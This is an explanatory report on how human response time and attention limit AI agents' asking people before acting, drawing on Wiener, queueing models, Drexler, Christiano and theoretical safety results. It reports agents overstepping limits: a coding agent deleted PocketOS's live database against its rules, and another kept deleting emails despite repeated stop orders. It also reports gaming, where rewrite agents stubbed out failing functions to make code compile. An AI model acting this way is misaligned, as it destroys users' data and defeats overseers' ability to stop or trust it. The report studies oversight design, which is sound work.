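# Human Latency and Attention as Limits on AI Systems Asking People Before They Act

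## Asking a person first: what it requires and how long it takes

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task. It runs commands, edits files or sends messages, reads the results and picks its next step. Many people who build or use agents want them to ask before a risky or unfamiliar step. Asking a person to make a decision before the AI acts on it is called escalation. It is among the simplest ways to keep people in charge of capable AI, but people take time to answer, and each can judge only a limited number of questions in a day.

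### What has to happen for an answer to count

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage their bookings. According to the founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it ran into login details that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database. Deleting it required an access token, which works like a password for programs, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. Crane had made the token for managing web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletion. The deletion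 took nine seconds. On Saturday morning people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were.

Suppose the agent had been about to delete the volume and had stopped to ask. Five things would have had to happen for a person's answer to save the database:

1. The AI recognises that this is a decision to ask about.
2. The question reaches a person who can answer it.
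3. That person understands what they are deciding.
4. The answer arrives in time.
5. The AI does what the answer says.

At PocketOS, the agent first failed to recognize that it should ask. Cursor's instructions and the project's rules both told the model not to run destructive commands unless asked. When Crane demanded an explanation afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it "should have asked you first". This explanation is poor evidence of what happened in the model before the deletion, since a language model can produce a plausible account of a mistake whether or not the account is true. But the guess it described fits the rest of what happened, because an agent that is wrong about where it is working may see no reason to ask. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and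 made much the same diagnosis: an agent works from an interpretation of its task, that interpretation can drift, and agents often misunderstand the difference between production and staging. A newer model made a similar mistake three months later. Antipov (2026) reported in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data.

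An agent that is willing to ask a person first still needs a way to reach one. Railway's API, the interface through which programs give it commands, carried out any request that came with a valid token, and no person saw the request first. Crane wanted Railway to add a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message or an email to the customer. A box that asks the user to type "DELETE" would not be enough, because an agent that can type commands can type that too.

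Understanding is the condition people most easily take for granted. If the agent had asked to delete a staging volume to clear a login error, Crane could reasonably have said yes. The agent apparently thought the volume was used only for staging, so its question would have included that mistake. Crane did not know how much the token could access, and would have approved the deletion without noticing the mistake.

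The agent probably had time to ask a person first. Nothing in Crane's account suggests that a login error in a test environment had to be fixed that Friday afternoon, and it could have waited until Monday. The nine seconds mattered only because the agent did not wait, which gave everyone else just that long to notice and step in.

An agent can fail to obey even when a person notices a problem, understands it and replies within minutes. Willison (2026) reproduced the account of Summer Yue, who had asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through an email inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until told. This had worked on a small test inbox, but the real one was so large that the software compacted the conversation, shortening the earlier text to make room, and the instruction to wait was lost. The agent began deleting emails. Yue, on a phone, asked at 6:00 pm what it was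 doing, told it at 6:01 not to do that, and ordered it to stop at 6:02 and again at 6:03. The commands continued until Yue ran to the computer and ended them.

The answer counts only if all five conditions hold. Even if each held 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only about 77 percent of the time.

One way to improve those odds is to enforce the important rules outside the model, as Ian Foster (2026) recommends in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*. He suggests using a small mechanism that engineers can check, which would block unsafe actions whatever the model proposes. If Railway's API had refused to delete any volume until the customer replied to an email, the agent would not have needed to recognise the danger and could not have disobeyed the reply. But somebody has to think of the dangerous action beforehand, which is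 easy in the case of deleting a volume, and write it into the mechanism.

Human instructions never cover every case, and the larger hope is that the AI can ask a person about the cases nobody thought of. People could then hand over work in small steps and settle each new kind of question as it came up, which this report calls incremental delegation. This depends on people answering well enough, soon enough and often enough, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener already doubted in 1960.

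### Latency and review capacity

"Soon enough" and "often enough" are separate requirements, and arguments about human oversight often run them together.

Latency is the time from the AI's question to a usable human answer, including the time the person takes to notice the question, understand it and decide. Whether it is too long depends on the time to harm, which is how long the decision can stay open before waiting does damage. An hour is acceptable for a question about a staging login but far too long for one about a share price. Review capacity is the number of questions the available people can judge properly in a given time.

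In trading, latency alone can rule out asking a person first. Firms place their computers next to an exchange's own machines so they can react first to a price change. Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) reports that around ten firms react within 2.83 microseconds (millionths of a second) in the most active products on the company's derivatives exchange. The exchange's equipment accounts for at least 2.787 microseconds of that, so the firms' own computers add no more than a few hundredths of a microsecond. Even if an exchange had only one such order a day and a hundred traders with nothing else to do but approve it, they would always respond too late.

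Review capacity can limit oversight even when there is no hurry. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's allegation that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted the files. Suppose the agent had instead asked about each file and waited for a reply. At five seconds per file, a reviewer would need about 67 hours, more than eight full working days. No answer would have come too late to protect a file, but the reviewer could not have finished within a working week and might well have stopped looking closely long before then. The same problem arises when supervising many agents. A supervisor can follow one in detail, as Foster observes, but not hundreds, and then has to choose which to check.

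Sometimes a person can neither respond fast enough nor attend to every decision. Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill examined 43 trading days on the London Stock Exchange in 2015 and counted the races in which fast traders compete for the same outdated price. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021) reports that the average race lasted 79 microseconds and that there were about 71,000 races a day in FTSE 350 shares, or more than two a second over a trading day of eight and a half hours. The average race was worth only about two pounds in profit, so nobody would pay a person to consider each one even if the person could respond in time.

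Latency and limited reviewer capacity require different remedies. Hiring more reviewers raises capacity but does not make each one read faster. A holding action, a safe and temporary step such as pausing a process or disconnecting a machine from its network, gives people more time to answer but does not reduce the number of questions. A shortage of capacity also adds to latency, because questions queue when they arrive faster than reviewers can answer them. Waits in the queue grow steeply even before the reviewers are fully busy.

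### In, on and out of the loop

How much human latency and attention limit a system depends on the person's role. A person in the loop approves each action before it happens. A person on the loop watches the system work and can stop it. A person out of the loop learns afterwards what happened.

These positions differ most in what happens when the person is silent. An agent with a person in the loop does not act without an answer, so a slow answer causes delay, whereas an agent with a person on the loop goes ahead, and the database can be lost before the person responds. Yue had meant to be in the loop, but the lost instruction left Yue on the loop. When the agent ignored the messages, Yue could not really stop anything until reaching the computer.

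Legal writers tend to have in mind a person who watches the agent as it works. In *Regulating AI Agents*, a study of the European Union's AI Act, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) hold that meaningful oversight requires people to monitor agents in real time and override them where necessary. They think this is hard to achieve when agents work at superhuman speed and scale and direct agents of their own. They also doubt the usual emergency tools, because an automatic kill-switch needs someone to specify its triggers in advance, and a rollback needs a safe earlier state, which may not exist after an irreversible action. Oversight also takes money and time, which reduces the benefit of using an agent. The reduction is greatest when a person must approve every action, since an agent that asks about everything saves its user very little work.

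Where a rollback is possible, though, a person who learns of an action late can still undo it. Railway's dashboard, the web page where customers manage their systems, already held deleted volumes for 48 hours before destroying them, but its API destroyed them at once. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the company had given the API the same 48-hour delay after the PocketOS deletion. Crane had nine seconds to intervene, while 48 hours is enough even for somebody who was asleep or on a plane. Abdelwahab describes the general aim as making destructive things slow and recoverable things fast. The method works for data that the company still holds. Railway did eventually recover PocketOS's database, but too late to help the rental firms on Saturday morning.

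### Some time scales

The figures for human speed come from several unrelated fields. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors Influencing the Latency of Simple Reaction Time*, had 1,469 people press a button when they saw a signal. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control from an automated car when there was no emergency. Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006), which drew on reviews at the technology company Cisco, advised reading code no faster than about 500 lines an hour. The committee in the table is the US Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates and has eight scheduled meetings a year.

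| Event | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange order: reaction of the fastest firms | under 2.83 microseconds | Deutsche Börse |
| Exchange order: average race between traders | 79 microseconds | NBER |
| Simple human reaction to a signal | 0.23 seconds | Woods and colleagues |
| An AI agent's step: deleting the PocketOS volume | 9 seconds | Crane |
| Taking over from an automated car | 2 to 26 seconds | Eriksson and Stanton |
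| Reading a 50-line page of code carefully | 6 minutes or more | Cohen's advised rate |
| Committee decision: gap between scheduled meetings | about 6½ weeks | Federal Open Market Committee calendar |

These comparisons are rough. The agent's nine seconds come from one incident, and a step can be much shorter, or much longer if the agent has to wait for a large program to run. People pressing a button in a laboratory already know what to do when the signal comes, so the 0.23 seconds excludes nearly everything that makes a real decision slow. The interest-rate committee can meet between scheduled dates when it has to.

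Even so, agents are much slower than trading systems. A trading firm's computer reacts some 80,000 times faster than a person can press a button, so no arrangement of people could approve its orders one at a time. The agent's step took about as long as a driver needs to take back the wheel. Someone who was already watching and knew that the deletion was wrong might have had just enough time to stop it. Finding out whether it was wrong takes much longer. In the six minutes a careful reader spends on one page of code, an agent that takes nine seconds per step completes forty more steps.

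## The pessimist case: answers come too late and too few

The fear that people will answer machines too late is much older than AI agents. Wiener (1960) set it out in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*. He was attacking the common reassurance that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it, so its makers can always step in and change what it does.

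### Wiener's argument

The pessimist case starts with speed, which can let a machine escape human control even if it is no cleverer than people. Over a limited range of tasks, machines already work faster and more precisely than people, so they can finish a job before anybody understands how they are doing it. Wiener granted that people may be able, in principle, to understand every machine they build, but understanding it may take them longer than the machine takes to act, perhaps years longer.

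Criticism that depends on this understanding then comes too late. People can still object, and they may be right, but the machine has already acted. Wiener compared them to a driver who reacts to a danger only after the car has hit the wall.

Wiener argued that people need information as well as an off switch to stop a machine in time. People with locomotor ataxia, a nervous disorder, can have sound muscles and still be unable to stand, because their legs send back no signal about their position. The owner of an automatic bottle factory can have a similar problem. If the factory is set to produce as much as possible, the owner could stop it on any day but still go bankrupt with a stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory is slow compared with a trading firm, but the owner still acts too late, because nearly all of the latency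 is the time it takes to notice that a decision is needed.

Wiener thought that machines that learn make this worse, because their designers lose track of the steps by which the machines reach a conclusion. His example was a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, using tactics the programmer had not foreseen.

In a passage that people still quote, Wiener concluded that if we cannot usefully interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure beforehand that the purpose we put into it is "the purpose which we really desire". For example, a machine that learned to fight from war games might sacrifice the country's survival to win on points under the rules of the game.

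Incremental delegation is meant to let people start without being sure of their instructions. If Wiener was right about the timing, it fails, because their later answers will not arrive in time to correct those instructions.

### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program of this kind, replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from the programmer's rules, and that it can do nothing until somebody has told it how to proceed.

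This answers the fear of a machine with a will of its own. Wiener had invited that reading by writing about genies, clever slaves and machines that come to dominate their makers. But the argument about speed also applies to a machine without a will, such as the bottle factory, which does exactly what its owner told it to do.

Samuel also granted the point about speed. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in *Fortune*, reported his explanation that the program won because its memory, accuracy and "prodigious speed" let it do in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. Nobody can check such an analysis during the game.

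Samuel therefore left open what happens when the programmer's instructions contain a mistake and the machine carries it out before anyone sees it. His own view makes that question more pressing, because if everything a machine does comes from its instructions, the result depends on getting them right before it starts, as Wiener had concluded. His claim about instructions also fits today's language models poorly, because developers train them on enormous numbers of examples and nobody writes down the rules by which a model picks its next step.

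Samuel had not changed his position two decades later. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and pointed to the good that computers had done. This was a fair judgment of the first two decades because, by Samuel's account, people had mainly used computers to store and process information, and much of that work leaves time to correct a mistake. But Samuel also remarked that Wiener, writing in the early 1950s, could not have foreseen how much faster computers would become, which is an odd criticism because Wiener later worried about their speed.

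Burck's article mentioned a similar worry from David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, that military computers would react too quickly for people to make the judgments that were nominally theirs. Burck thought such warnings were one-sided because they were based on supposition rather than experience. Since then, flash crashes in financial markets and fast-spreading computer worms have provided some experience of computers acting too quickly for people to intervene.

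### The argument in 2026

Wiener wrote about one machine and one owner. Writers in 2026 have extended the argument to many machines, because a company can now run hundreds of agents at once and each can start others.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which is mainly about who is legally responsible for what agents do, argues that even a single agent already acts too fast and too often for the responsible person to control, and that the problem becomes acute when one person or a few answer for many agents. The paper relies partly on Kolt, who co-wrote the study of the EU's AI Act described earlier, and who concludes that human oversight and monitoring are not enough on their own. It also cites Zhu and colleagues' observation that oversight is hardest to scale up where a task is easy to do and hard to verify. The PocketOS deletion fits that description, since checking it properly would have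 meant finding out what else used the volume.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when reviewers receive too many requests. They come to trust what the machine produces, then approve it by reflex, and may eventually lose the skills they would need to judge it. This can go on for a long time before a failure gets through. The organisation then has something like Wiener's ataxia, because it still has people assigned to stop the machine but receives no signal that they no longer do so.

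*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they are running, rather than rely on checks before or after. Developers build agents to be flexible, so testers cannot list everything an agent might do, and testing long chains of actions costs more than most companies can afford. Reviewing the finished output misses many errors, and some actions are irreversible by then. The paper offers this as a reason to design better oversight, but a pessimist can draw a gloomier conclusion from the same premises, because people are least able to keep up with agents while they are running.

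The strongest current form of the case combines these claims. Someone has to judge what agents do while they do it. One agent already works faster than a person can follow, and the number of agents can grow much faster than the number of people qualified to judge them. Reviewers under that pressure stop looking closely, and a company that waits for them falls behind competitors that do not. The case does not depend on the AI being hostile or cleverer than people, or on any single action being over in a fraction of a second.

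### One reviewer and a queue

A small model shows how quickly the pressure builds. Suppose that a reviewer needs two minutes on average to answer a question, and so can answer 30 an hour. Questions arrive at random moments, and the time each one takes varies at random too, with many short ones and a few long ones. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) makes the same assumption about how long human experts take over tasks that an AI has passed to them. The mean time from question to answer, in hours, is then

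1 / (30 − questions per hour).

Now give this reviewer a fleet of agents that takes 1,000 actions an hour.

| Questions per hour | Share of actions escalated | Reviewer busy | Mean time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.5% | 50% of the time | 4 minutes |
| 27 | 2.7% | 90% | 20 minutes |
| 29 | 2.9% | 97% | 1 hour |
| 30 | 3% | 100% | grows without limit |

At 27 questions an hour, each new question has an average of nine others ahead of it. The reviewer takes 18 minutes to answer those and two more to answer the new one. Adding two questions an hour triples the average time to an answer, from 20 minutes to an hour. At 30 questions an hour, the reviewer can no longer catch up. Because questions arrive at random, the reviewer is sometimes idle and can't make up the lost time later, so the backlog grows for as long as the agents keep working. Agents that handle 97 out of 100 actions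 without help can still ask enough questions to cause this.

*Queue & AI* (2026) applies the same condition to teams that check AI drafts, requiring that the work take strictly fewer hours of attention than the team can supply. In its model, mistakes that a reviewer misses can also come back later as extra work, so a reviewer who hurries to clear the queue may lengthen it.

Some waits are much longer than the averages in the table. When the mean is 20 minutes, one question in twenty takes more than an hour. *SARC* (2026), a design for governing AI agents, compares the expected wait with the period in which people can still undo the action. If the wait is longer, asking does no good, even if the queue is stable. In the model here, at 27 questions an hour, the answer would come too late more than a third of the time for an action that people could undo for 20 minutes. *SARC* treats silence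 as a refusal. This prevents the harm from acting without an answer, but the work doesn't get done, and refusing may itself do damage where harm would come quickly.

Hiring helps more than the table might suggest. At 30 questions an hour, the mean time grows without limit with one reviewer, but a second sharing the same queue would bring it under three minutes. Pessimists worry more about growth. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) shows that if demand for review of an institution's AI output keeps growing at a steady rate and review capacity stays fixed, the share that people review must fall towards zero. One reviewer can answer questions about 3 percent of 1,000 actions an hour, 0.3 percent of 10,000 and 0.03 percent of 100,000. The arithmetic is right, but the reviewer still answers 30 questions an hour in each case. Whether that is enough depends on how many of the actions needed a person's judgment,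 which the falling percentage doesn't measure.

The model is also too optimistic in assuming that a reviewer who is busy 97 percent of the time judges as well as one who is busy half the time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if people try to review every action with equal care, the agents' output can keep rising until the reviewers skim, the queue stalls or the team weakens the rule. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) includes fatigue in its model of people who approve coding agents' actions. In that model, safety is highest when the agents ask about some actions but not all, and it falls if they ask more or less often than that.

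### Whole projects

Objections about speed usually bring to mind fast-moving situations, such as a missile in flight or a changing share price. The newer claim is that, over weeks, agents can work faster than people can review what they do, even when no single step is urgent.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a software product that a team at OpenAI built without writing any code by hand. Three engineers, later seven, directed the company's Codex agents for five months. The agents produced about a million lines of code and some 1,500 pull requests (proposed changes to a program), often working on one task for six hours or more while the engineers slept. The engineers could review changes but did not have to, and over time they handed almost all reviewing to other agents. For a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code, but they stopped because they could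 not keep up.

Lopopolo's reason was that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Nothing in the project had to happen within a second or even a day, but agents produce nothing while they wait. At the 500 lines an hour that Jason Cohen advises, reading a million lines takes 2,000 hours, roughly three quarters of the working hours of three engineers over five months. They could have read everything, but they would have had little time left for anything else. Lopopolo's claim about corrections holds for an internal product with a few hundred users, where a bad change can be fixed the next day, but it would not have held for PocketOS's database.

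The rewrite of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, is a more extreme case. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer used Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments, from the programming language Zig to Rust. About 64 copies of Claude worked at a time, and it took 11 days from the start of the translation until it was merged into the main version of the code.

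At Cohen's rate, reading just the original would take 1,071 hours, or nearly 27 working weeks. Eleven days contain 264 hours, so a person who never slept could have read about a quarter of it. The finished change added 1,009,272 lines, which would take about 2,020 hours to read, a full working year. At their fastest the agents wrote 1,300 lines a minute, and 156 people would have to read at once to keep up.

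So Sumner relied mostly on tests to check the program, rather than reading all of it. Bun's test suite contained about 60,000 tests on Linux, which together checked more than a million statements about what the program should do. The tests were written in TypeScript, a third language, so they could run on both the old program and the new one. Two more copies of Claude reviewed each change with instructions to find faults. Sumner read a lot of the new code alongside the original, checked that the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and merged the translation only once every test had passed on all six platforms.

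Sumner counted 19 known regressions from the rewrite, things that used to work and stopped working, and the team has fixed them all. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, and his count leaves out any faults that nobody has found yet. Even so, 19 is a small number for a program of this size. Most of the regressions came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. In one case, a line ran normally in the developers' version but was missing from the version meant for users. A careful human reader could easily have missed it too, so a year of reading probably wouldn't have worked better than the tests.

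Bun was unusually well suited to this kind of checking. A translation succeeds if the new program behaves as the old one did, and Bun's developers had spent years writing tests of that behaviour. Lopopolo's team had no old program to compare against, and the agents wrote the tests as well as the code. Such tests can confirm that the program does what the agents thought the task was, but not that they understood the task correctly.

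In the Bun project, agents were told to get all the parts of the program to compile (to convert without errors into something a computer can run), and they replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. This was Wiener's problem on a small scale, since the agents followed the instruction literally and produced an imitation of what the engineer wanted. Sumner noticed the placeholders while watching samples of the output and changed the instructions, and the agents stopped within hours. One person could not have read a quarter of the code, but the samples were enough for him to catch the problem in time to correct it.

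Sumner also made the decisions that shaped the whole project, including whether to attempt the rewrite, whether to redesign the program or translate it as it stood, what rules the translation should follow, and whether to merge the result. Before running the agents on 1,448 files, Sumner tried the method on three. Almost eight weeks after the merge, the new version was still in public testing, so there was plenty of time to decide what to do with the code even though the agents had written it faster than anybody could read.

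### How far the argument reaches

The pessimist case shows, by simple arithmetic, that people cannot approve every action of a large and busy fleet of agents. Better models will not change this, since a more capable agent does not make its reviewer read faster.

To show that people cannot make the important decisions, a pessimist must also show that those decisions are too numerous, too urgent, or impossible to pick out from the rest. Figures for the total speed and volume of agents' work do not establish any of these. If one action in 10,000 deserved a person's judgment, a fleet of agents taking 1,000 actions an hour would produce one question every ten hours, and the reviewer could spend a whole morning on it.

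Wiener's bottle factory supports both sides. The owner had six months to act, and checking the warehouse once a week would have been enough, without approving individual bottles. But the important decision, whether to keep making bottles, never came up, because the factory's instructions always settled what to do next. An AI that asks only when a step looks risky or unfamiliar could fail in the same way, by taking thousands of ordinary steps towards a result that nobody wanted.

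## The optimist case: questions can be rare and most decisions can wait

Optimists accept that nobody can approve every action of a busy fleet of AI systems, but they don't think keeping control requires it. They believe that people need to make far fewer decisions, that most of these can wait for hours or months, and that one good answer can settle many later cases.

### Fast work, slow choices

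An AI can carry out a task quickly even if people take their time choosing the task. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, granted that competition would push people to hand tactical decisions to machines, because anyone who steers a missile or places each trade by hand will lose to someone who does not. But strategic decisions guide action over a long period, so their quality usually matters more than their speed. An AI that could make an excellent strategic decision could also offer people a set of excellent options, and they would lose little by taking time to choose.

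Drexler's example was American nuclear strategy, which officials have revised over decades even though it provides for an immediate counterstrike. But a plan that people chose slowly can still leave somebody only minutes to judge whether a warning of attack is real. Drexler expected that surprises requiring a whole new strategy at superhuman speed would be rare, particularly if people had planned with good AI advice, but he offered no data to support this.

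Drexler made a similar argument about AI research. People slow the research down if they take part in every step, but they can set its goals, judge its results and watch for danger while it continues. Sumner played much the same role in the Bun rewrite. But Drexler's argument was about basic research, which need not affect the outside world until somebody builds an application from it. It is less reassuring about an agent that can reach a customer's live database.

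Choosing from a list also leaves a good deal of power with whoever writes it. Drexler proposed training AI advisers to find options that would work well if people adopted them, without rewarding the advisers for getting those options adopted. He conceded that developers competing for users might still produce advice that is more appealing than useful.

### When a question is worth asking

A decision that can wait may still be too trivial to ask about. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft worked on this problem in the 1990s with LookOut, an assistant that read a user's email and helped schedule meetings. LookOut could open the calendar, ask or do nothing, and a needless question annoyed people much as an unwanted calendar did. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) proposed that the software compare the expected value of each choice, given how likely the user was to want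 help.

Suppose a right guess is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Asking always leads to the right result but interrupts the user, so it is worth 0.8. The assistant should open the calendar if it is more than 80 percent sure the user wants it, do nothing if it is less than 20 percent sure, and ask in between. If the user is so busy that asking is worth only 0.4, the assistant should never ask, because going with the likelier guess is worth at least 0.5.

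The same comparison gives a rule for an agent about to take a risky step. Let p be the chance that the step is a mistake and L the loss if it is. Acting without asking then has an expected cost of p × L. Let q be the chance that a person who is asked catches the mistake, c the cost of that person's attention and d the cost of the delay. Asking still leaves the mistakes that the person misses, which cost (1 − q) × p × L on average, and adds c + d. So the agent should ask when

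q × p × L > c + d.

If a step has a 2 percent chance of causing a $10,000 loss, and a person would always catch the mistake, asking saves $200 on average. Asking costs $35, with $5 for the person's attention and $30 for the delay, so the agent should ask. The table changes one or two of these numbers at a time.

| Change to the example | Saved by asking | Cost of asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
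| None | $200 | $35 | Yes |
| The chance of a mistake is 0.2% | $20 | $35 | No |
| The person catches one mistake in ten | $20 | $35 | No |
| Delay costs $1,000 a minute and the answer takes 10 minutes | $200 | $10,005 | No |
| Delay costs the same, but a mistake would cost $10 million | $200,000 | $10,005 | Yes |

When delay costs $1,000 a minute, the original question is worth asking only if the answer comes within 12 seconds. If the agent could take a holding action, such as pausing the job, that reduced the cost of waiting to $10 a minute, the person would have more than 19 minutes to answer.

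The rule depends on numbers that the agent may get wrong. The PocketOS agent apparently thought it was working only on a test system, so its estimate of p would have been close to zero, and no value of L it was likely to consider would have made it ask. The value of q has to come from experiments on how well people judge what they are shown, and it may be far below 1.

The rule also treats each question separately, but each question to a busy reviewer delays others. The reviewer in the earlier queue model answers 30 questions an hour on average. If delay costs $90 an hour and 27 questions arrive each hour, an extra question waits 20 minutes, which costs $30, and adds three hours in total to the waits of other questions, which costs $270. Adding $5 for the reviewer's attention brings the full cost to $305, so a question worth $200 is no longer worth asking. If only 15 questions arrive each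 hour, the full cost is $17. An agent needs information about how busy its reviewer is, and should save its questions for more serious matters when the queue is long.

### One answer for many cases

An answer is worth more if it also settles later cases. As Drexler pointed out, a company that runs thousands of copies of an agent can pool what they learn, so a correction to one copy improves them all. In the table, asking about a step with a 0.2 percent chance of a mistake saves $20 and costs $35. If the answer settles ten such steps, it saves $200 for the same $35. But a wrong answer spreads in the same way, and could cause the same loss ten times before anybody notices.

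Paul Christiano, a researcher on the control of advanced AI, used this idea to answer the objection about latency in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*. Before each action, a machine predicts what a person would tell it to do and follows the prediction. It also consults a real person about a small random share of its decisions, perhaps one in 100,000. That person can take hours to answer, even if the machine acted in seconds, because the answer improves later predictions. A fleet that took 1,000 actions an hour would ask one question every 100 hours.

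But the answer may come too late to stop the action it concerns. If the machine wrongly predicts that people would accept a certain kind of action, it will take about 100,000 such actions on average before the random check selects one. That delay may be tolerable for small purchases, but not for deleting databases. Christiano accepted that a machine with a weak understanding of people might have to consult them regularly. In Arbital's *Efficient feedback* he considered using people's time on the cases from which a system would learn most, and acknowledged that the cost of human feedback might remain a long-term obstacle.

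Random checks have an advantage over checks the machine chooses for itself. As Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains, a machine that cannot predict which decisions people will check cannot behave well only on those. The sample also changes as the machine's work changes, so the company does not keep relying on old answers when conditions are new. A company could use random checks to find mistakes the machine does not suspect, and the cost rule to decide when the machine should stop and wait.

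Christiano's optimism about the predictions comes from his view of corrigibility, meaning an AI's tendency to help people correct its mistakes, stay informed and remain in control. *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) discusses "approval-directed" agents, which choose the action they expect their overseer to rate most highly. Such an agent doesn't need detailed knowledge of human values to predict that people object to being lied to, or that they want a machine to turn off when they press the off button. If it is slightly wrong about what people want, it can still work out that they would want the error corrected.

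This replies directly to Wiener, who thought people had to be sure of a machine's purpose before they started it. Christiano thought they only needed to get the purpose close enough to right for the machine to help them fix the rest.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is much more pessimistic about AI, had objected that a machine might seem corrigible while it was less capable than people, then behave in unforeseen ways once it surpassed them. Christiano answered that corrigibility would be part of how the machine reasons, rather than a principle it might later reconsider. But he granted that a system that has learned to be corrigible can fail where its learning is unreliable, and that corrigibility does not adequately protect against this. Such failures are an obvious risk in unfamiliar situations, which is also where people most need the machine to ask.

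### What theorists have proved about asking for help

Most theories of machine learning assume that a learner can recover from its mistakes, so it can learn by trial and error. Several theorists have instead studied learners that might not recover from a mistake but can ask a mentor what he or she would do. They wanted to know whether such a learner could stay safe while asking less and less often.

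*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) studies an agent that receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. The agent starts with a large set of possible descriptions of the world and updates the probability of each with new evidence. To plan, it takes the most probable descriptions until their probabilities add up to a threshold β, such as 95 percent. It rates each possible plan by the expected reward under whichever of these descriptions is worst for that plan, and it prefers the plan with the highest rating.

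The agent hands the decision to the mentor if even its best plan is worthless in the worst case. It also defers at random, more often when the mentor seems likely to do much better than the agent's own cautious plan. Cohen and Hutter proved that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of asking tends to zero over time. Questions become rare because the descriptions that remain probable come to make the same predictions as the true one, so the agent has less and less reason to think the mentor would do better.

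They also proved a result about safety. Let E be any event that a computer could recognise within certain limits of time and memory, such as the loss of a database, even if nobody has thought to describe it to the agent. If E has never happened, then

probability that the agent never causes E on its own ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (k × w),

where w is the probability that the agent first gave to the true description of the world and k is a constant that depends on E. The proof imagines a second world that is identical to the real one until E happens and gives no reward ever after. As long as E has not happened, no evidence can tell these worlds apart. If β is high enough, the agent always takes the second world into account, and any plan that causes E looks worthless.

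This is close to what incremental delegation needs, since it covers dangers that nobody listed beforehand. But the agent must be very cautious. If k × w is one in a thousand, β must be at least 0.99999 to keep the risk below 1 percent. The theorem also does not establish when questions become rare, and Cohen and Hutter had no practical way to compute what such an agent should do in a complicated world.

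Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, did find rates. Their agent faces T situations in sequence, each described by n numbers, and in each it either acts or asks a mentor. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of surviving the whole run. An agent that takes a one-in-a-thousand risk at each of 10,000 steps has about one chance in 22,000 of surviving them all. The agent never sees these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the mentor's chance of surviving the run minus its own.

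The agent can reuse answers because of an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Write m(x) for the mentor's action in situation x, and s(x, a) for the chance that action a avoids catastrophe there. For any two situations x and y,

|s(x, m(x)) − s(x, m(y))| ≤ K × distance between x and y,

where K is a constant. In other words, using the mentor's answer from a very similar situation adds very little risk.

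Even this is not enough in general. The right action might switch back and forth across thousands of narrow ranges of situations, so knowing it in one range doesn't help in the next. An agent that asks about only a few ranges has to guess in the others. Each wrong guess is only slightly dangerous, but over a long run they make catastrophe almost certain. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the share of decisions an agent asks about falls to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, the highest possible value.

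The result becomes positive if the mentor's way of deciding belongs to a known family of rules that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. (In one version of the theorem, the situations must also not be concentrated too tightly.) The agent keeps a weighted list of candidate rules and sometimes asks at random to find out which ones agree with the mentor, so it makes few mistakes. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from any in which the mentor chose the action it is considering, so the mistakes that remain are cheap. If situations stay within a fixed range, then up to a constant factor,

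- expected regret is at most T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T;
- the expected share of steps with a question is at most T^(−1/(4n+2)) × log T.

Both tend to zero as the run gets longer. The share of questions falls because each answer also covers similar situations, and after enough answers most new situations are close to an earlier one.

The share of steps on which the agent asks a question can fall extremely slowly. Ignoring the formula's logarithm, halving that share takes 64 times as many steps when one number describes a situation, and about four trillion times as many when describing it takes ten numbers. An agent might do much better, because the formula gives only an upper limit. But the number of questions can rise even as the share falls. With one number per situation, a run ten times as long may still need nearly seven times as many answers.
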